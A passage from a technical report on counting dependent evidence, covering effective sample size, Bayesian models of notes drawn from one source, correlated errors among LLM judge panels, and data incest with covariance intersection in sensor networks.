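The main objection to counting each origin once is that it treats a fresh reading of a source like a copy of it. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who each read the same new book in their field and come to accept its claim. A novice has more reason to believe the claim after hearing from both experts than from only one, because each has judged the book separately. Lackey held that any principle that gives dependent opinions no weight is plausible only when one opinion rests entirely on another.

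Counting each origin once can discard evidence. In the earlier example of Dietrich and List's model with a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing fresh readings justify a posterior of about 0.741. Counting the newsletter once gives only 0.650, while counting every note gives 0.865. Compared with using the correct posterior, undercounting adds about 0.008 to the Brier score on average, and overcounting adds about 0.015.

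Counting each origin once is therefore the smaller mistake in this case, but it also removes the agent's reason to check its work, since a second reading that confirms the first can never raise its confidence. The loss is greatest when the source is accurate and the agent reads it poorly. If the newsletter is never wrong and the agent's misreadings are unrelated, three agreeing notes are conditionally independent, and the correct posterior is the full 0.865 even though all three came from one document.

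## Discounting by correlation: the effective number of notes

A second reading of the newsletter gives the purchasing agent more information than a copy of its first note, but less than a separate letter from the supplier. The agent can give the second reading partial weight if it knows how strongly the errors in its notes correlate. It can use that correlation to calculate the effective number of notes, which is the number of independent notes that would carry the same information.

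### The variance of an average

The correction is easiest to derive for numerical estimates. Suppose *n* notes each estimate the same quantity, such as a company's revenue. Each estimate has error variance *v*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n*−1) covariances of *ρv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

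*v* × (1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*) / *n*.

The average of *k* independent estimates has variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*n*−1)*ρ*).

The effective number is *n* at *ρ* = 0, where the agent should count every note, and 1 at *ρ* = 1, where it should count the origin once. Three notes count as 1.88 independent ones at *ρ* = 0.3 and 1.36 at *ρ* = 0.6.

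Survey statisticians, following Leslie Kish, call the denominator the design effect. Interviewers save travel by visiting several households on the same street, but neighbours tend to resemble one another. With 20 households per street and a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the design effect is 1.95, so the 20 interviews are about as precise as ten with households chosen at random.

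As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.6 it stays below 1.67, so all notes after the third together add only 0.30. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for sources with normally distributed errors and found the upper bounds "remarkably low". Even an unlimited supply of dependent sources can be worth much less to a decision maker than knowing the truth. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that an extra expert usually adds very little when their errors correlate with those of the existing experts.

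Real forecasters show the same levelling-off. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) derives an exact expression for how the error of a simple average of professional forecasts falls as the group grows. The expression depends only on the average dispersion and average dependence of the forecast errors. Across groups of a given size, simple averages therefore behave as if every pair of forecasters were equally correlated.

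### Source errors and reading errors

To use the formula, an agent needs a value for *ρ*. Bara derives one for reports from a single document by separating source error from reading error. Let *Θ* be a firm's true revenue. A memo gives the figure *E* = *Θ* + *ε*, where the source error *ε* has variance *σ*². Each report on the memo gives *E* + *η*, where the reading error *η* has variance *ν*² and differs from report to report. All the errors are normally distributed.

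When an agent averages *m* reports, the reading errors partly cancel and their variance shrinks to *ν*²/*m*. The source error is the same in every report, so its variance stays at *σ*². The precision of the average, which is one divided by its variance, is therefore

1 / (*σ*² + *ν*²/*m*) = *m* / (*ν*² + *mσ*²).

However many reports the agent collects, the precision can't exceed 1/*σ*², the precision of the memo itself.

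Two reports of the same memo share only the source error, so their errors correlate at *ρ* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *ν*²). With this *ρ*, the precision of *m* reports equals the precision of one report times the effective number from the design-effect formula. If the agent never misreads, *ν*² is zero, *ρ* is 1, and further reports add nothing. If the memo is never wrong, *σ*² is zero and the reports' errors are independent. Reports from separate memos have separate source errors, so the agent can calculate the precision for each memo and add the results.

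The formula changes if an agent tends to misread a memo in the same way each time. If any two reading errors have correlation *γ*, all the reports share a part of the reading error, with variance *γν*², that doesn't average out. The highest precision the agent can reach therefore falls from 1/*σ*² to 1/(*σ*² + *γν*²).

### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested this on the invented revenue memos described earlier. Bara first used 100 companies to estimate the two variances, about 2,519 for the source and 5,108 for the reading, which give *ρ* = 0.33. The main test used 300 other companies, each with 1 to 32 reports on a single memo. For every set of reports, the software calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time.

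When the software treated the reports as independent, the share of ranges that contained the truth fell from 94.0% with one report to 26.3% with 32. With 32 reports, the typical error was about 5.5 times the uncertainty the software had calculated. With the shared-source formula, the share never fell below 85.0%.

A second test kept the number of reports at 16 and spread them over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 memos. The gap between the two methods narrowed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos both gave ranges that contained the truth 92.7 per cent of the time. Having many reports did no harm when each came from its own memo.

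The shared-source formula still fell short of 0.95 coverage because the model repeated its own misreadings. If the reading errors had been independent, the error variance of the average should have fallen from about 7,630 with one report to 2,680 with 32, but it fell only from 9,177 to 7,510. Bara estimated *γ* at 0.719 from the first 100 companies. With that value, the formula's ranges contained the truth between 94.0 and 95.3 per cent of the time for every number of reports. Bara decided to test this version after seeing the simpler one fail, but set its parameters without using the 300 test companies.

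With *γ* included, the correlation between two reports on the same memo is 0.81 instead of 0.33. Thirty-two reports are then worth 1.22 independent ones, and adding more reports can never raise that above 1.23. The ratio of the measured variances, 9,177/7,510, is also 1.22. Counting each memo once would therefore have been nearly right on this task.

The experiment covers one small model and one kind of document. A more careful agent would probably gain even less from rereading, because most of its error would come from the memo. An agent that makes many errors, but different ones each time, would gain more.

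### Notes with unequal ancestry

An agent's notes seldom all correlate equally. Suppose it has five notes from the newsletter, whose errors correlate at 0.9, and one note from a phone call, whose error is independent of the others. The correlations fit in a 6 × 6 table, the correlation matrix *R*, with 1 on the diagonal and each pair's correlation elsewhere. The effective number is then

**1**ᵀ*R*⁻¹**1**,

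where **1** is a column of ones. To calculate it, the software inverts the matrix and adds up all the entries of the result. If every pair has the same correlation, this equals the design-effect formula.

The five newsletter notes count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.9), or 1.09, effective notes, and the phone call adds 1, for a total of 2.09. A shortcut is to average the correlations first. Ten of the fifteen pairs correlate at 0.9 and five at 0, so the average is 0.6, and the design-effect formula gives 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.50.

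The shortcut gives the phone call too little weight. Its figure of 1.50 is correct for a plain average of the six notes, in which the five newsletter notes get five-sixths of the weight. The matrix formula gives the precision of the best weighted average, in which the phone call gets 48 per cent of the weight and each newsletter note gets about 10 per cent.

The matrix can also handle notes that share only some of their origins. Suppose one merged note averages figures from the newsletter and an invoice, while another averages the same newsletter figure with one from a phone call. If the three origins are independent and equally precise, the errors of the merged notes correlate at 0.5. Together they are worth 1.33 independent merged notes. Each merged note is as precise as two origins, so the pair is worth 2.67 origins. The agent loses a third of an origin because averaging the two merged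 notes gives the newsletter half of the weight instead of a third. The software has to remove exact copies before inverting the matrix, because a matrix that contains two identical notes has no inverse.

Biologists use the same formula when they compare species. Related species resemble one another because they inherited the same traits, so 25 plant species are not 25 independent observations. In *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, Ané (2008) assumes that a trait such as flower size drifts at random along each branch of the family tree. Two species share all the drift before their lineages split, so their correlation is the fraction of the tree's height they share. For estimating the common ancestor's flower size, the 25 plants had an effective number of 5.54. In another tree, 49 mammals had an effective number of only 6.11.

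Notes can form a tree like an evolutionary one, with the truth at the root and errors in place of evolutionary change. If the notes share one source, a single branch runs from the truth to that source, and the notes split off from there. Ané proved that the effective number can't exceed *kT*/*t*, where *k* is the number of branches leaving the root, *t* is the length of the shortest of those branches and *T* is the height of the tree. With a single source, *k* is 1, *t* is *σ*² and *T* is *σ*² + *ν*², so the limit is again 1/*ρ*. To raise it, an agent needs notes from another origin, which add a branch at the root.

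Fifteen well-chosen species gave nearly the same effective number as the full set in both of Ané's trees. The best choices tend to be species whose lineages split off early. An agent with room for only a few notes could similarly prefer notes with different origins to several from one document, provided it has a record of the tree that links its notes. Biologists can usually reconstruct their trees from genetic data.

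Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, points out that Ané's number measures only how precisely the sample estimates the ancestral value. To measure biodiversity, he prefers to add up the part of each species' variation that the other species can't predict. His formula gives 2.35 for the six notes. An agent trying to find the truth needs Ané's figure of 2.09, because the truth corresponds to the ancestral value.

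### What a panel of language models is worth

Several studies in 2026 applied the design-effect formula to panels of language models that judge the same item, much as different models might read the same newsletter. The relevant correlation, *δ*, is the dependence between the correctness of two verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

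The average dependence was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. A second formula that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. The first five judges were worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent judges would be expected to fail together less than once. Question difficulty explains little of the dependence, because the average dropped to 0.060 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty.

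Varying the instructions or adding more judges didn't help much in other studies. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions, and the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared weak and strong judges at picking the better of two responses. Ten judges built on small open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were equivalent to only 1.41, although each was right more than 90 per cent of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

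| Panel | Mean dependence (δ) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| 10 judges from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| 21 configurations of 7 models | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 models, three language tasks | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied) | 1.97 to 2.23 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. On a shared set of 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, while that of five small models, worth 2.77 votes, was right 70.5 per cent of the time. The 21 configurations in Scarinci and colleagues matched the final labels 95.0 per cent of the time, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers accepted most labels without review when the panel agreed with them. Even so, 2.6 independent votes can be strong evidence. If each is right 90 per cent of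 the time and they agree, they justify a confidence above 0.99.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. The 32 judges counted as about two votes for picking the most common human answer, and as 2.3 to 3.8 for reproducing how human answers were spread over the options. They counted as 4.2 to 6.5 for measuring how varied their deviations from the human answers were. A developer who used this last range to judge the evidence for the most common answer would overestimate its strength by a factor of two or three.

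Another mistake is to use the correlation between scores in the formula, which needs the correlation between errors. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) calculated limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges from the correlations between the judges' scores. But good judges' scores correlate partly because they all follow the real quality of the responses, so these limits are probably too low.

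### From effective number to confidence

The same discount applies to the log-odds of a claim. Suppose a firm's revenue is either 450 or 550, and each estimate alone would shift the log-odds by some amount. If the errors are independent, the agent adds the shifts. If the errors are normal and equally correlated, the correct total is that sum divided by the design effect.

An agent can use the same rule as an approximation for yes-or-no notes. If three agreeing notes with reliability 0.65 were independent, they would add 3 × 0.619 = 1.857 to the log-odds. At *δ* = 0.3 the design effect is 1.6, and dividing by it gives 1.161, or a probability of about 0.761. At *δ* = 0.6 the design effect is 2.2, and the probability is about 0.699. Both probabilities fall between the 0.865 for independent notes and the 0.650 for copies.

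The same discount applies when notes disagree. If a phone call contradicts three newsletter notes that have a dependence of 0.3, the newsletter counts as 1.88 notes for the claim and the call as one against, so the probability is 0.632. Counting every note gave 0.775 in that case, and counting each origin once gave 0.5. Bara describes a similar method, published by Wu in 2026, that sorts sources with a common origin into blocks and applies the discount within each block.

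The formula is exact only for equally correlated normal errors. For yes-or-no notes, the correct posterior also depends on how the dependence arose. In Dietrich and List's model with *δ* = 0.3, it is 0.741 instead of 0.761.

We can roughly check the discount against real verdicts in Kohli's data. The nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 90.9 per cent of those answers were correct. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time when they all agreed. If we assume that the three possible answers are equally likely and that wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong answers, the discounted count of 2.18 votes gives a confidence of about 0.92. The match with 90.9 per cent is partly luck, since the answers were not equally likely, but the discount removed nearly all of the overconfidence.

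The dependence among Kohli's judges could be measured because the correct answers were known. An agent also needs cases with known answers, since a poor estimate of the correlation can undo much of the benefit of discounting. In Bara's experiment, a correlation of 0.33 made 32 reports count as 2.85 independent ones, more than twice the 1.22 calculated from the measured errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples. An agent can do this by checking a sample of its notes, including several from the same document, against what turned out to be true.

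## Computing the posterior from a model of how the notes were derived

The correlation discount summarizes everything an agent knows about the origin of its notes in one number. The agent can instead model the process that produced them. The claim is true or false, the newsletter is right or wrong about it, and each note reports the newsletter correctly or misreads it. The agent sees only the notes, but it can calculate how probable they would be for each thing the newsletter could have said. It adds up these probabilities, weighting each by how likely the newsletter was to say that if the claim is true, then repeats the sum for the claim being false. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. The result is correct if the model matches the real process, so most of the disagreement is about which model to use.

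### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers use models of this kind to study testimony. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) gives two conditions under which agreement between reports makes their content more probable. The reports must be conditionally independent, and each must be partially reliable, making its content more probable but not certain.

C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about the second condition. Lewis thought that each report needed some credibility of its own before agreement could add any. BonJour replied that agreement between independent witnesses could create credibility even if no single report had any. Olsson sides with Lewis. A report with no credibility of its own is as likely when its content is false as when it is true, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and a hundred such reports do the same. Olsson is less strict about independence.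 If one witness slightly influences another, their agreement still counts, though for less.

L. Jonathan Cohen held that the less probable a claim was beforehand, the more probable it becomes when witnesses agree on it. Olsson objected, and the arithmetic supports him if reliability is fixed. Two independent notes that agree, each with reliability 0.65, multiply the odds by 3.45 whatever the prior, so a claim that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.78 and one that starts at 0.1 rises only to 0.28.

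Cohen's claim can hold when a witness who doesn't know the answer has many wrong answers to choose from. Suppose each of two witnesses has an even chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise names a suspect at random. If they independently name the same person, the probability that they are right is 0.90 with two suspects, 0.93 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred, because two guessers rarely pick the same name from a long list. By the same reasoning, three notes that give the same exact date for the end of valve production are strong evidence if they come from separate sources. But copied notes would also share the date, so the agent has to rule out copying before it gives the detail extra weight.

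### Several readings from one instrument

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, ask how much a scientist can learn from an instrument that may not work. They represent the problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Their instrument is perfectly reliable with probability *t*. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive reading with probability *g* whatever the facts.

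Two positive readings from one instrument multiply the odds of the measured fact by

(*t* + (1−*t*)*g*²) / ((1−*t*)*g*²).

One positive reading from each of two separate instruments multiplies them by

(*t* + (1−*t*)*g*)² / ((1−*t*)*g*)².

Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive reading raises confidence whether it comes from the same instrument or a different one, and that two instruments do better than one only if 2(1−*t*)(1−*g*) is less than 1. In their counterexample, *t* and *g* are both 0.2, and the instrument tests a consequence that holds 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. From even odds, two positive readings raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80 if they come from one instrument and 0.77 if they come from two.

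Repeated agreement is evidence that the instrument works, because a randomizer with *g* = 0.2 would give two positive readings only 4 per cent of the time. In the counterexample, the probability that the single instrument is reliable rises from 0.20 to 0.38 after the first positive reading and to 0.76 after the second. With two instruments, the probability that each is reliable reaches only 0.46. When *t* is already high, repeated agreement can raise it only slightly, and separate instruments are better.

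An agent can get this benefit only from fresh readings. Suppose it doesn't know whether its software extracts tables from newsletters correctly or produces nonsense. If it processes the newsletter again and gets the same answer, the software is less likely to be producing nonsense. A copy of the first note would match that note whether or not the software works, so the factor *g*² in the first formula becomes *g*, and the odds are the same as after a single reading. In the counterexample, confidence stays at 0.65 and trust at 0.38 however many copies the agent stores.

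A second report from the same source can even lower confidence if it concerns a different fact. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the supplier is leaving the valve business. A supplier that is leaving discontinues each of its valves this year with probability 0.5, and one that is staying discontinues each with probability 0.1. The newsletter has an even chance of being reliable, but an unreliable newsletter announces that a valve is being discontinued 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is true. One such announcement raises the probability that the supplier is leaving from 0.50 to 0.58. An announcement about a second valve lowers it to 0.56, because the agent now has more reason to think the newsletter would make these announcements regardless of the facts. The probability that the newsletter is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.25 after the first announcement and to 0.14 after the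 second.

### Sources that repeat their errors

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like randomizers. If an economist computes a misleading correlation, perhaps because a third factor drives both variables, computing it again from the same data will give an equally misleading result. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that it had measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, a result later traced to a fault in its equipment. Claveau argues that rerunning the same experiment would have persuaded nobody, since critics already suspected a systematic error.

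Claveau therefore changes one assumption. An unreliable source has a fixed bias and gives the same answer every time, though the agent doesn't know in advance which answer that will be. A second reading from the source then has to agree with the first, so it adds nothing. Two separate sources always give stronger evidence than one.

The two assumptions can give very different results. Suppose an instrument works with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives either answer with equal probability, so that a single reading is right with probability 0.65. Three agreeing readings justify a confidence of 0.816 if a broken instrument gives a new random answer each time, and 0.650 if it repeats its first answer.

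Claveau also criticises Bovens and Hartmann for considering only sources whose reliability is either fully shared or fully independent. When he allows degrees in between, more independence usually helps. The exceptions arise only when the agent thinks each source has less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable, and they cover about 2 per cent of the possible parameter combinations. Claveau and Grenier describe these exceptions as confined to sources that are very likely unreliable.

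A language model that rereads a document falls between a randomizer and an instrument with a fixed bias. In Bara's experiment, the model repeated much, but not all, of its misreading. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) covers some of the cases in between, with reliable instruments that make random errors and biased instruments that don't always err in the same direction.

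### The exact posterior for notes from one document

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, combine shared and separate errors in a model of yes-or-no claims that has an exact solution. The structure is the one Dietrich and List proposed for juries. The newsletter is right with probability *a*. Each fresh note flips what the newsletter indicates with probability *e*, independently of the other notes. If *k* notes support the claim and *m* oppose it, the probability of seeing them when the claim is true is

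*a*(1−*e*)ᵏ*e*ᵐ + (1−*a*)*e*ᵏ(1−*e*)ᵐ.

The first term covers the case where the newsletter is right, the *k* supporting notes read it correctly and the *m* opposing notes misread it. The second covers the case where the newsletter is wrong, the supporting notes misread it and the opposing notes read it correctly. When the claim is false, *a* and 1−*a* swap. The agent doesn't need to know whether the newsletter was right, because the sum covers both cases.

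The reliability *r* of a single note and the dependence *δ* between two notes determine both parameters:

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 4(1−*δ*)*r*(1−*r*))) / 2 and *a* = (*r*−*e*) / (1−2*e*).

At *r* = 0.65 and *δ* = 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199. Three agreeing notes then have probability 0.387 if the claim is true and 0.135 if it is false. The odds are 2.87 to 1, which gives a posterior of 0.741 from even prior odds. Shao and colleagues express the value of each further agreeing note in units of one independent note:

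| Dependence (δ) | *a* | *e* | Second note adds | Third note adds | Three notes are worth | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.650 |

The first row describes a newsletter that is never wrong, and the last row an agent that never misreads.

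In the rows between, additional notes mainly make the agent surer of what the newsletter says. At *δ* = 0.3, the agent is 80 per cent sure after one note, 94 per cent after two agreeing notes and 98.5 per cent after three. The third note adds little because the agent is already nearly sure what the newsletter says, and rereading the newsletter cannot show whether it is right.

When notes from one newsletter disagree, a supporting note and an opposing note cancel exactly, because the factor *e*(1−*e*) appears in every term. Two notes against one therefore count as one note for any dependence below 1 (at 1, the notes can't disagree).

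The agent combines several origins by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If a phone call with reliability 0.65 contradicts the three newsletter notes at *δ* = 0.3, the odds fall from 2.87 to 1.54, which is a probability of 0.607. The correlation discount gave 0.632.

A copied note has no independent reading error, so the agent leaves it out of the formula. If the three newsletter notes are a first reading, a write-back copy of that reading and one fresh reading, only two notes count and the posterior is 0.720. Each note's provenance record therefore has to show both which document the note came from and whether the agent opened that document when it wrote the note.

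### How the simpler rules compare

Shao and colleagues compared simpler rules with the exact posterior in a set-up where two independent sources each produce three notes with reliability 0.65, and the prior probability of the claim is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For each rule, they calculated the average squared difference between its probability and the exact posterior, which is also the amount the rule adds to the expected Brier score.

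| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every note | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count the earliest note from each origin | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count the majority of each origin's notes as one note | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Delete notes with identical wording, then count | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |

Counting every note is exact when the errors are independent (*δ* = 0). The majority rule is the best of these rules at *δ* = 0.3 and 0.6, and at full dependence both it and the earliest-note rule are exact. The earliest-note rule never beats the majority rule, and it beats counting every note only at *δ* = 0.6 and above. At *δ* = 0, the earliest-note rule adds 0.0447 to an unavoidable Brier score of 0.1331, an increase of about a third.

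The earliest-note and majority rules both give each origin one vote, and they differ only when an origin's three notes split two to one. The majority rule then gives the origin the weight of one note, which is exactly right. The earliest note is in the minority in a third of these splits, and the earliest-note rule then votes for the wrong side. At *δ* = 0.3, about 48 per cent of origins split, so this happens for about one origin in six. An agent that counts each origin once should therefore still read all of an origin's notes before deciding which side gets its vote.

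Deleting notes with identical wording does badly because wording is a poor guide to which source a note came from. In half of the test cases, all the notes used the same sentence, so the rule merged notes from both sources. In the other half, every note used a different sentence, so the rule deleted nothing and did no better than counting every note.

### Where the correlation discount fails

The correlation discount is exact for normal errors, but for a yes-or-no claim it drifts away from the exact posterior as agreeing notes pile up. At *r* = 0.65 and a dependence of 0.3, the two methods compare as follows:

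| Agreeing notes | Correlation discount | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.803 | 0.748 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.749 |
| Unlimited | 0.887 | 0.749 |

Suppose the agent may cancel an order once it is 80 per cent sure. With the discount, it would cancel after five agreeing notes, although no number of notes from this newsletter can justify being more than 74.9 per cent sure.

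The discount fails for a yes-or-no source because its answer can't vary in strength. When several notes report that a firm's revenue is far above some threshold, each one makes it more likely that the figure in the memo is too, and a figure further from the threshold is stronger evidence. The effective number can therefore rise to 1/*ρ*, which is 3.33 here. A newsletter that reports only whether production will stop has two possible answers. Once a few notes have made clear which one it gave, the rest add almost nothing, and even an unlimited supply of agreeing notes is worth only 1.77 independent ones.

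When the notes disagree, the discount instead understates the evidence. With two notes for the claim and one against, it divides the net evidence of one note by 1.6 and gives a probability of 0.596, but the exact posterior is 0.650.

At this level of dependence, ten readings of one newsletter are unanimous only about 11 per cent of the time, so the discount is less inaccurate on average than the table suggests. Across all possible combinations of notes, with even prior odds, its mean squared distance from the exact posterior is 0.0016 for three notes and 0.0047 for ten. Counting the majority as one note gives larger distances, 0.0044 and 0.0090, because it ignores how repeated readings can make the agent surer of what the newsletter says. An agent that can't use the exact formula therefore still does better with the discount in this case, as long as it treats high values with suspicion.

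### Merged notes

Merged notes don't fit the formula directly, since one note may draw on several documents. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles them by representing each report as a point in a graph, linked to the reports it came from. A report inherits its parents' observations and may add new ones. To compute the posterior, the software collects every relevant observation behind the reports and counts each one once, no matter how many reports passed it on.

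Suppose one merged note rests on the newsletter and an invoice, and another on the same newsletter and a phone call. The distinct origins are the newsletter, the invoice and the call. If each supports the claim with reliability 0.65, the posterior is 0.865. An agent that counted two origins for each merged note would count the newsletter twice and reach 0.922. If the agent later writes a summary of both merged notes, the summary adds no new origin, so the posterior stays the same. A new observation also shifts the log-odds by the same amount however often the agent has repeated the earlier ones.

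Huang and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about a source's reliability. They start by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and update this with the source's record. After *c* correct and *w* incorrect reports, the expected reliability is (*c*+1)/(*c*+*w*+2), which is 0.65 for a source with 12 correct and 6 incorrect reports. Two separate observations from this source are slightly dependent because they share its unknown reliability. If they agree, the posterior is 0.765, compared with 0.775 for observations from two different sources with the same record. A source with no record has an expected reliability of 0.5, and its reports don't change the posterior however often they agree. This fits Olsson's condition that each report needs some credibility of its own.

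The method assumes that a merged note passes on its observations accurately. If merging has added a causal claim that no document supports, as in Liu and Zhao's example of the move to Boston, the set of origins will make that claim look well supported. The agent would have to check that each origin supports the specific claim. Huang and colleagues also give the method the links between reports, so an agent without a provenance record can't apply it.

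### Unknown parameters

An agent rarely knows *a* and *e*. Shao and colleagues gave both numbers to the language models they tested. When they instead described the dependence only in words, two models that had matched the exact posterior in every case matched it in fewer than half.

A developer can estimate *e* without knowing which claims are true, by having the agent reread many newsletters of one kind and measuring how often two fresh notes on the same newsletter disagree. The probability of disagreement is 2*e*(1−*e*), which is 32 per cent at *e* = 0.199. If the model keeps making the same mistake, its notes will agree and the estimate of *e* won't include the mistake. This doesn't harm the posterior as long as *a* is the probability that the newsletter, as this model tends to read it, is right.

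To estimate *a*, the developer needs many claims whose truth can be checked. Suppose 65 of 100 notes from separate newsletters are right, and the developer already has an accurate value for *e*. The estimate of *a* is 0.749, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.59 to 0.90. With 1,000 checked notes, the range narrows to between 0.70 and 0.80. Because the agent's confidence cannot exceed *a*, uncertainty about *a* carries over to the agent's answer.

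For a claim that rests on one newsletter, the agent can use the average value of *a* for newsletters of that kind. The likelihood formula is linear in *a*, so the average gives the correct posterior. But the average must also match the kind of claim. A trade newsletter may be right 95 per cent of the time about products already withdrawn and 60 per cent of the time about planned withdrawals, and an agent that pools the two will have too little confidence in the first and too much in the second.

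Even with the correct values of *r* and *δ*, the posterior can be wrong, because the model may be wrong. In the earlier example of an instrument that works with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks its answer anew each time, the correctness of two readings correlates at about 0.23. With the same reliability and correlation, the formula of Shao and colleagues gives 0.761 for three agreeing notes, where the randomizer model gives 0.816. As the number of agreeing notes grows, the formula levels off at 0.774, while the randomizer model approaches certainty. The developer would have to know whether the source's errors persist from one reading to the next, which checking a single note from each document can't reveal.

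## Assuming the worst when the correlation is unknown

An agent has to know how its notes were produced to compute an exact posterior, and even the correlation discount needs a value for the correlation. An agent that finds three agreeing notes with no record of where they came from has neither. It can instead use a rule that gives their agreement no more weight than the least favourable relation between the notes would allow. Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles with sensor networks developed such rules because their networks kept counting the same measurement more than once.

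### Evidence that returns to its sender

Suppose two radar stations track the same aircraft. Station A sends its estimate to station B, which combines it with its own measurement and sends the result back. If A treats B's report as independent, it counts its own measurement twice. McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa (2003), in *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network*, call this data incest and warn that it usually adds false confidence to a biased estimate. The problem is worst when every station communicates with every other.

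Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a car and a truck that both track a van and exchange their estimates. When the car's software treated the truck's estimates as independent, it tracked the van fairly well at first. As the double counting built up, the software's calculated uncertainty about the van's path became so small that it gave new measurements too little weight. When the van turned left at a junction, the estimate overshot the turn.

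*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives an example closer to an agent's memory. A customer posts a poor rating of a restaurant, and a second customer, influenced by it, posts another. The first customer returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts a third. An agent makes the same mistake when it stores an answer based on its newsletter note, later retrieves both, and takes the answer as confirmation of the note. The second customer had at least eaten at the restaurant, but the agent's stored answer contains no new observation.

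### Subtracting what two reports share

An agent that knows the notes' history can remove the double counting exactly. In the earlier example, both merged notes draw on the newsletter, so adding their log-odds counts it twice. Subtracting the newsletter's log-odds of 0.619 once gives the correct posterior of 0.865.

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy extend this subtraction to larger networks. The administrator of a review site uses the record of who had seen which reports to calculate a weight for each earlier report. In one of their examples, a fifth report draws on the third and fourth, each of which already includes the first and second. The third and fourth get a weight of 1, and the first and second get a weight of −1, so the first two are counted only once. The fifth reporter then reaches the same belief as someone who had seen the whole history.

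The method works only if every report with a non-zero weight is still available. If the second report can't reach the fifth reporter, nobody can subtract it there. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy prove that exact removal is then impossible. Agents can have the same problem when software replaces notes with a merged one, as *MEMOIR* does. The provenance record may show that two merged notes both draw on the newsletter, but the agent may no longer have the newsletter's separate contribution to subtract.

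Hamdi and Krishnamurthy don't consider networks whose history is unknown. Agents often face that situation, because their notes may have no recorded ancestry.

### Covariance intersection

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule for combining estimates when their correlation is unknown, called covariance intersection. Let two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ have error variances *v*₁ and *v*₂. If the errors were independent, the precisions 1/*v*₁ and 1/*v*₂ would add up. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of them, with a weight *ω* between 0 and 1:

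1/*v* = *ω*/*v*₁ + (1−*ω*)/*v*₂

*x* = *v* × (*ωx*₁/*v*₁ + (1−*ω*)*x*₂/*v*₂).

Evidence behind both estimates gets a total weight of *ω* + (1−*ω*) = 1, so the rule counts it once. Evidence behind only one estimate gets a weight below 1, unless the other estimate has zero weight.

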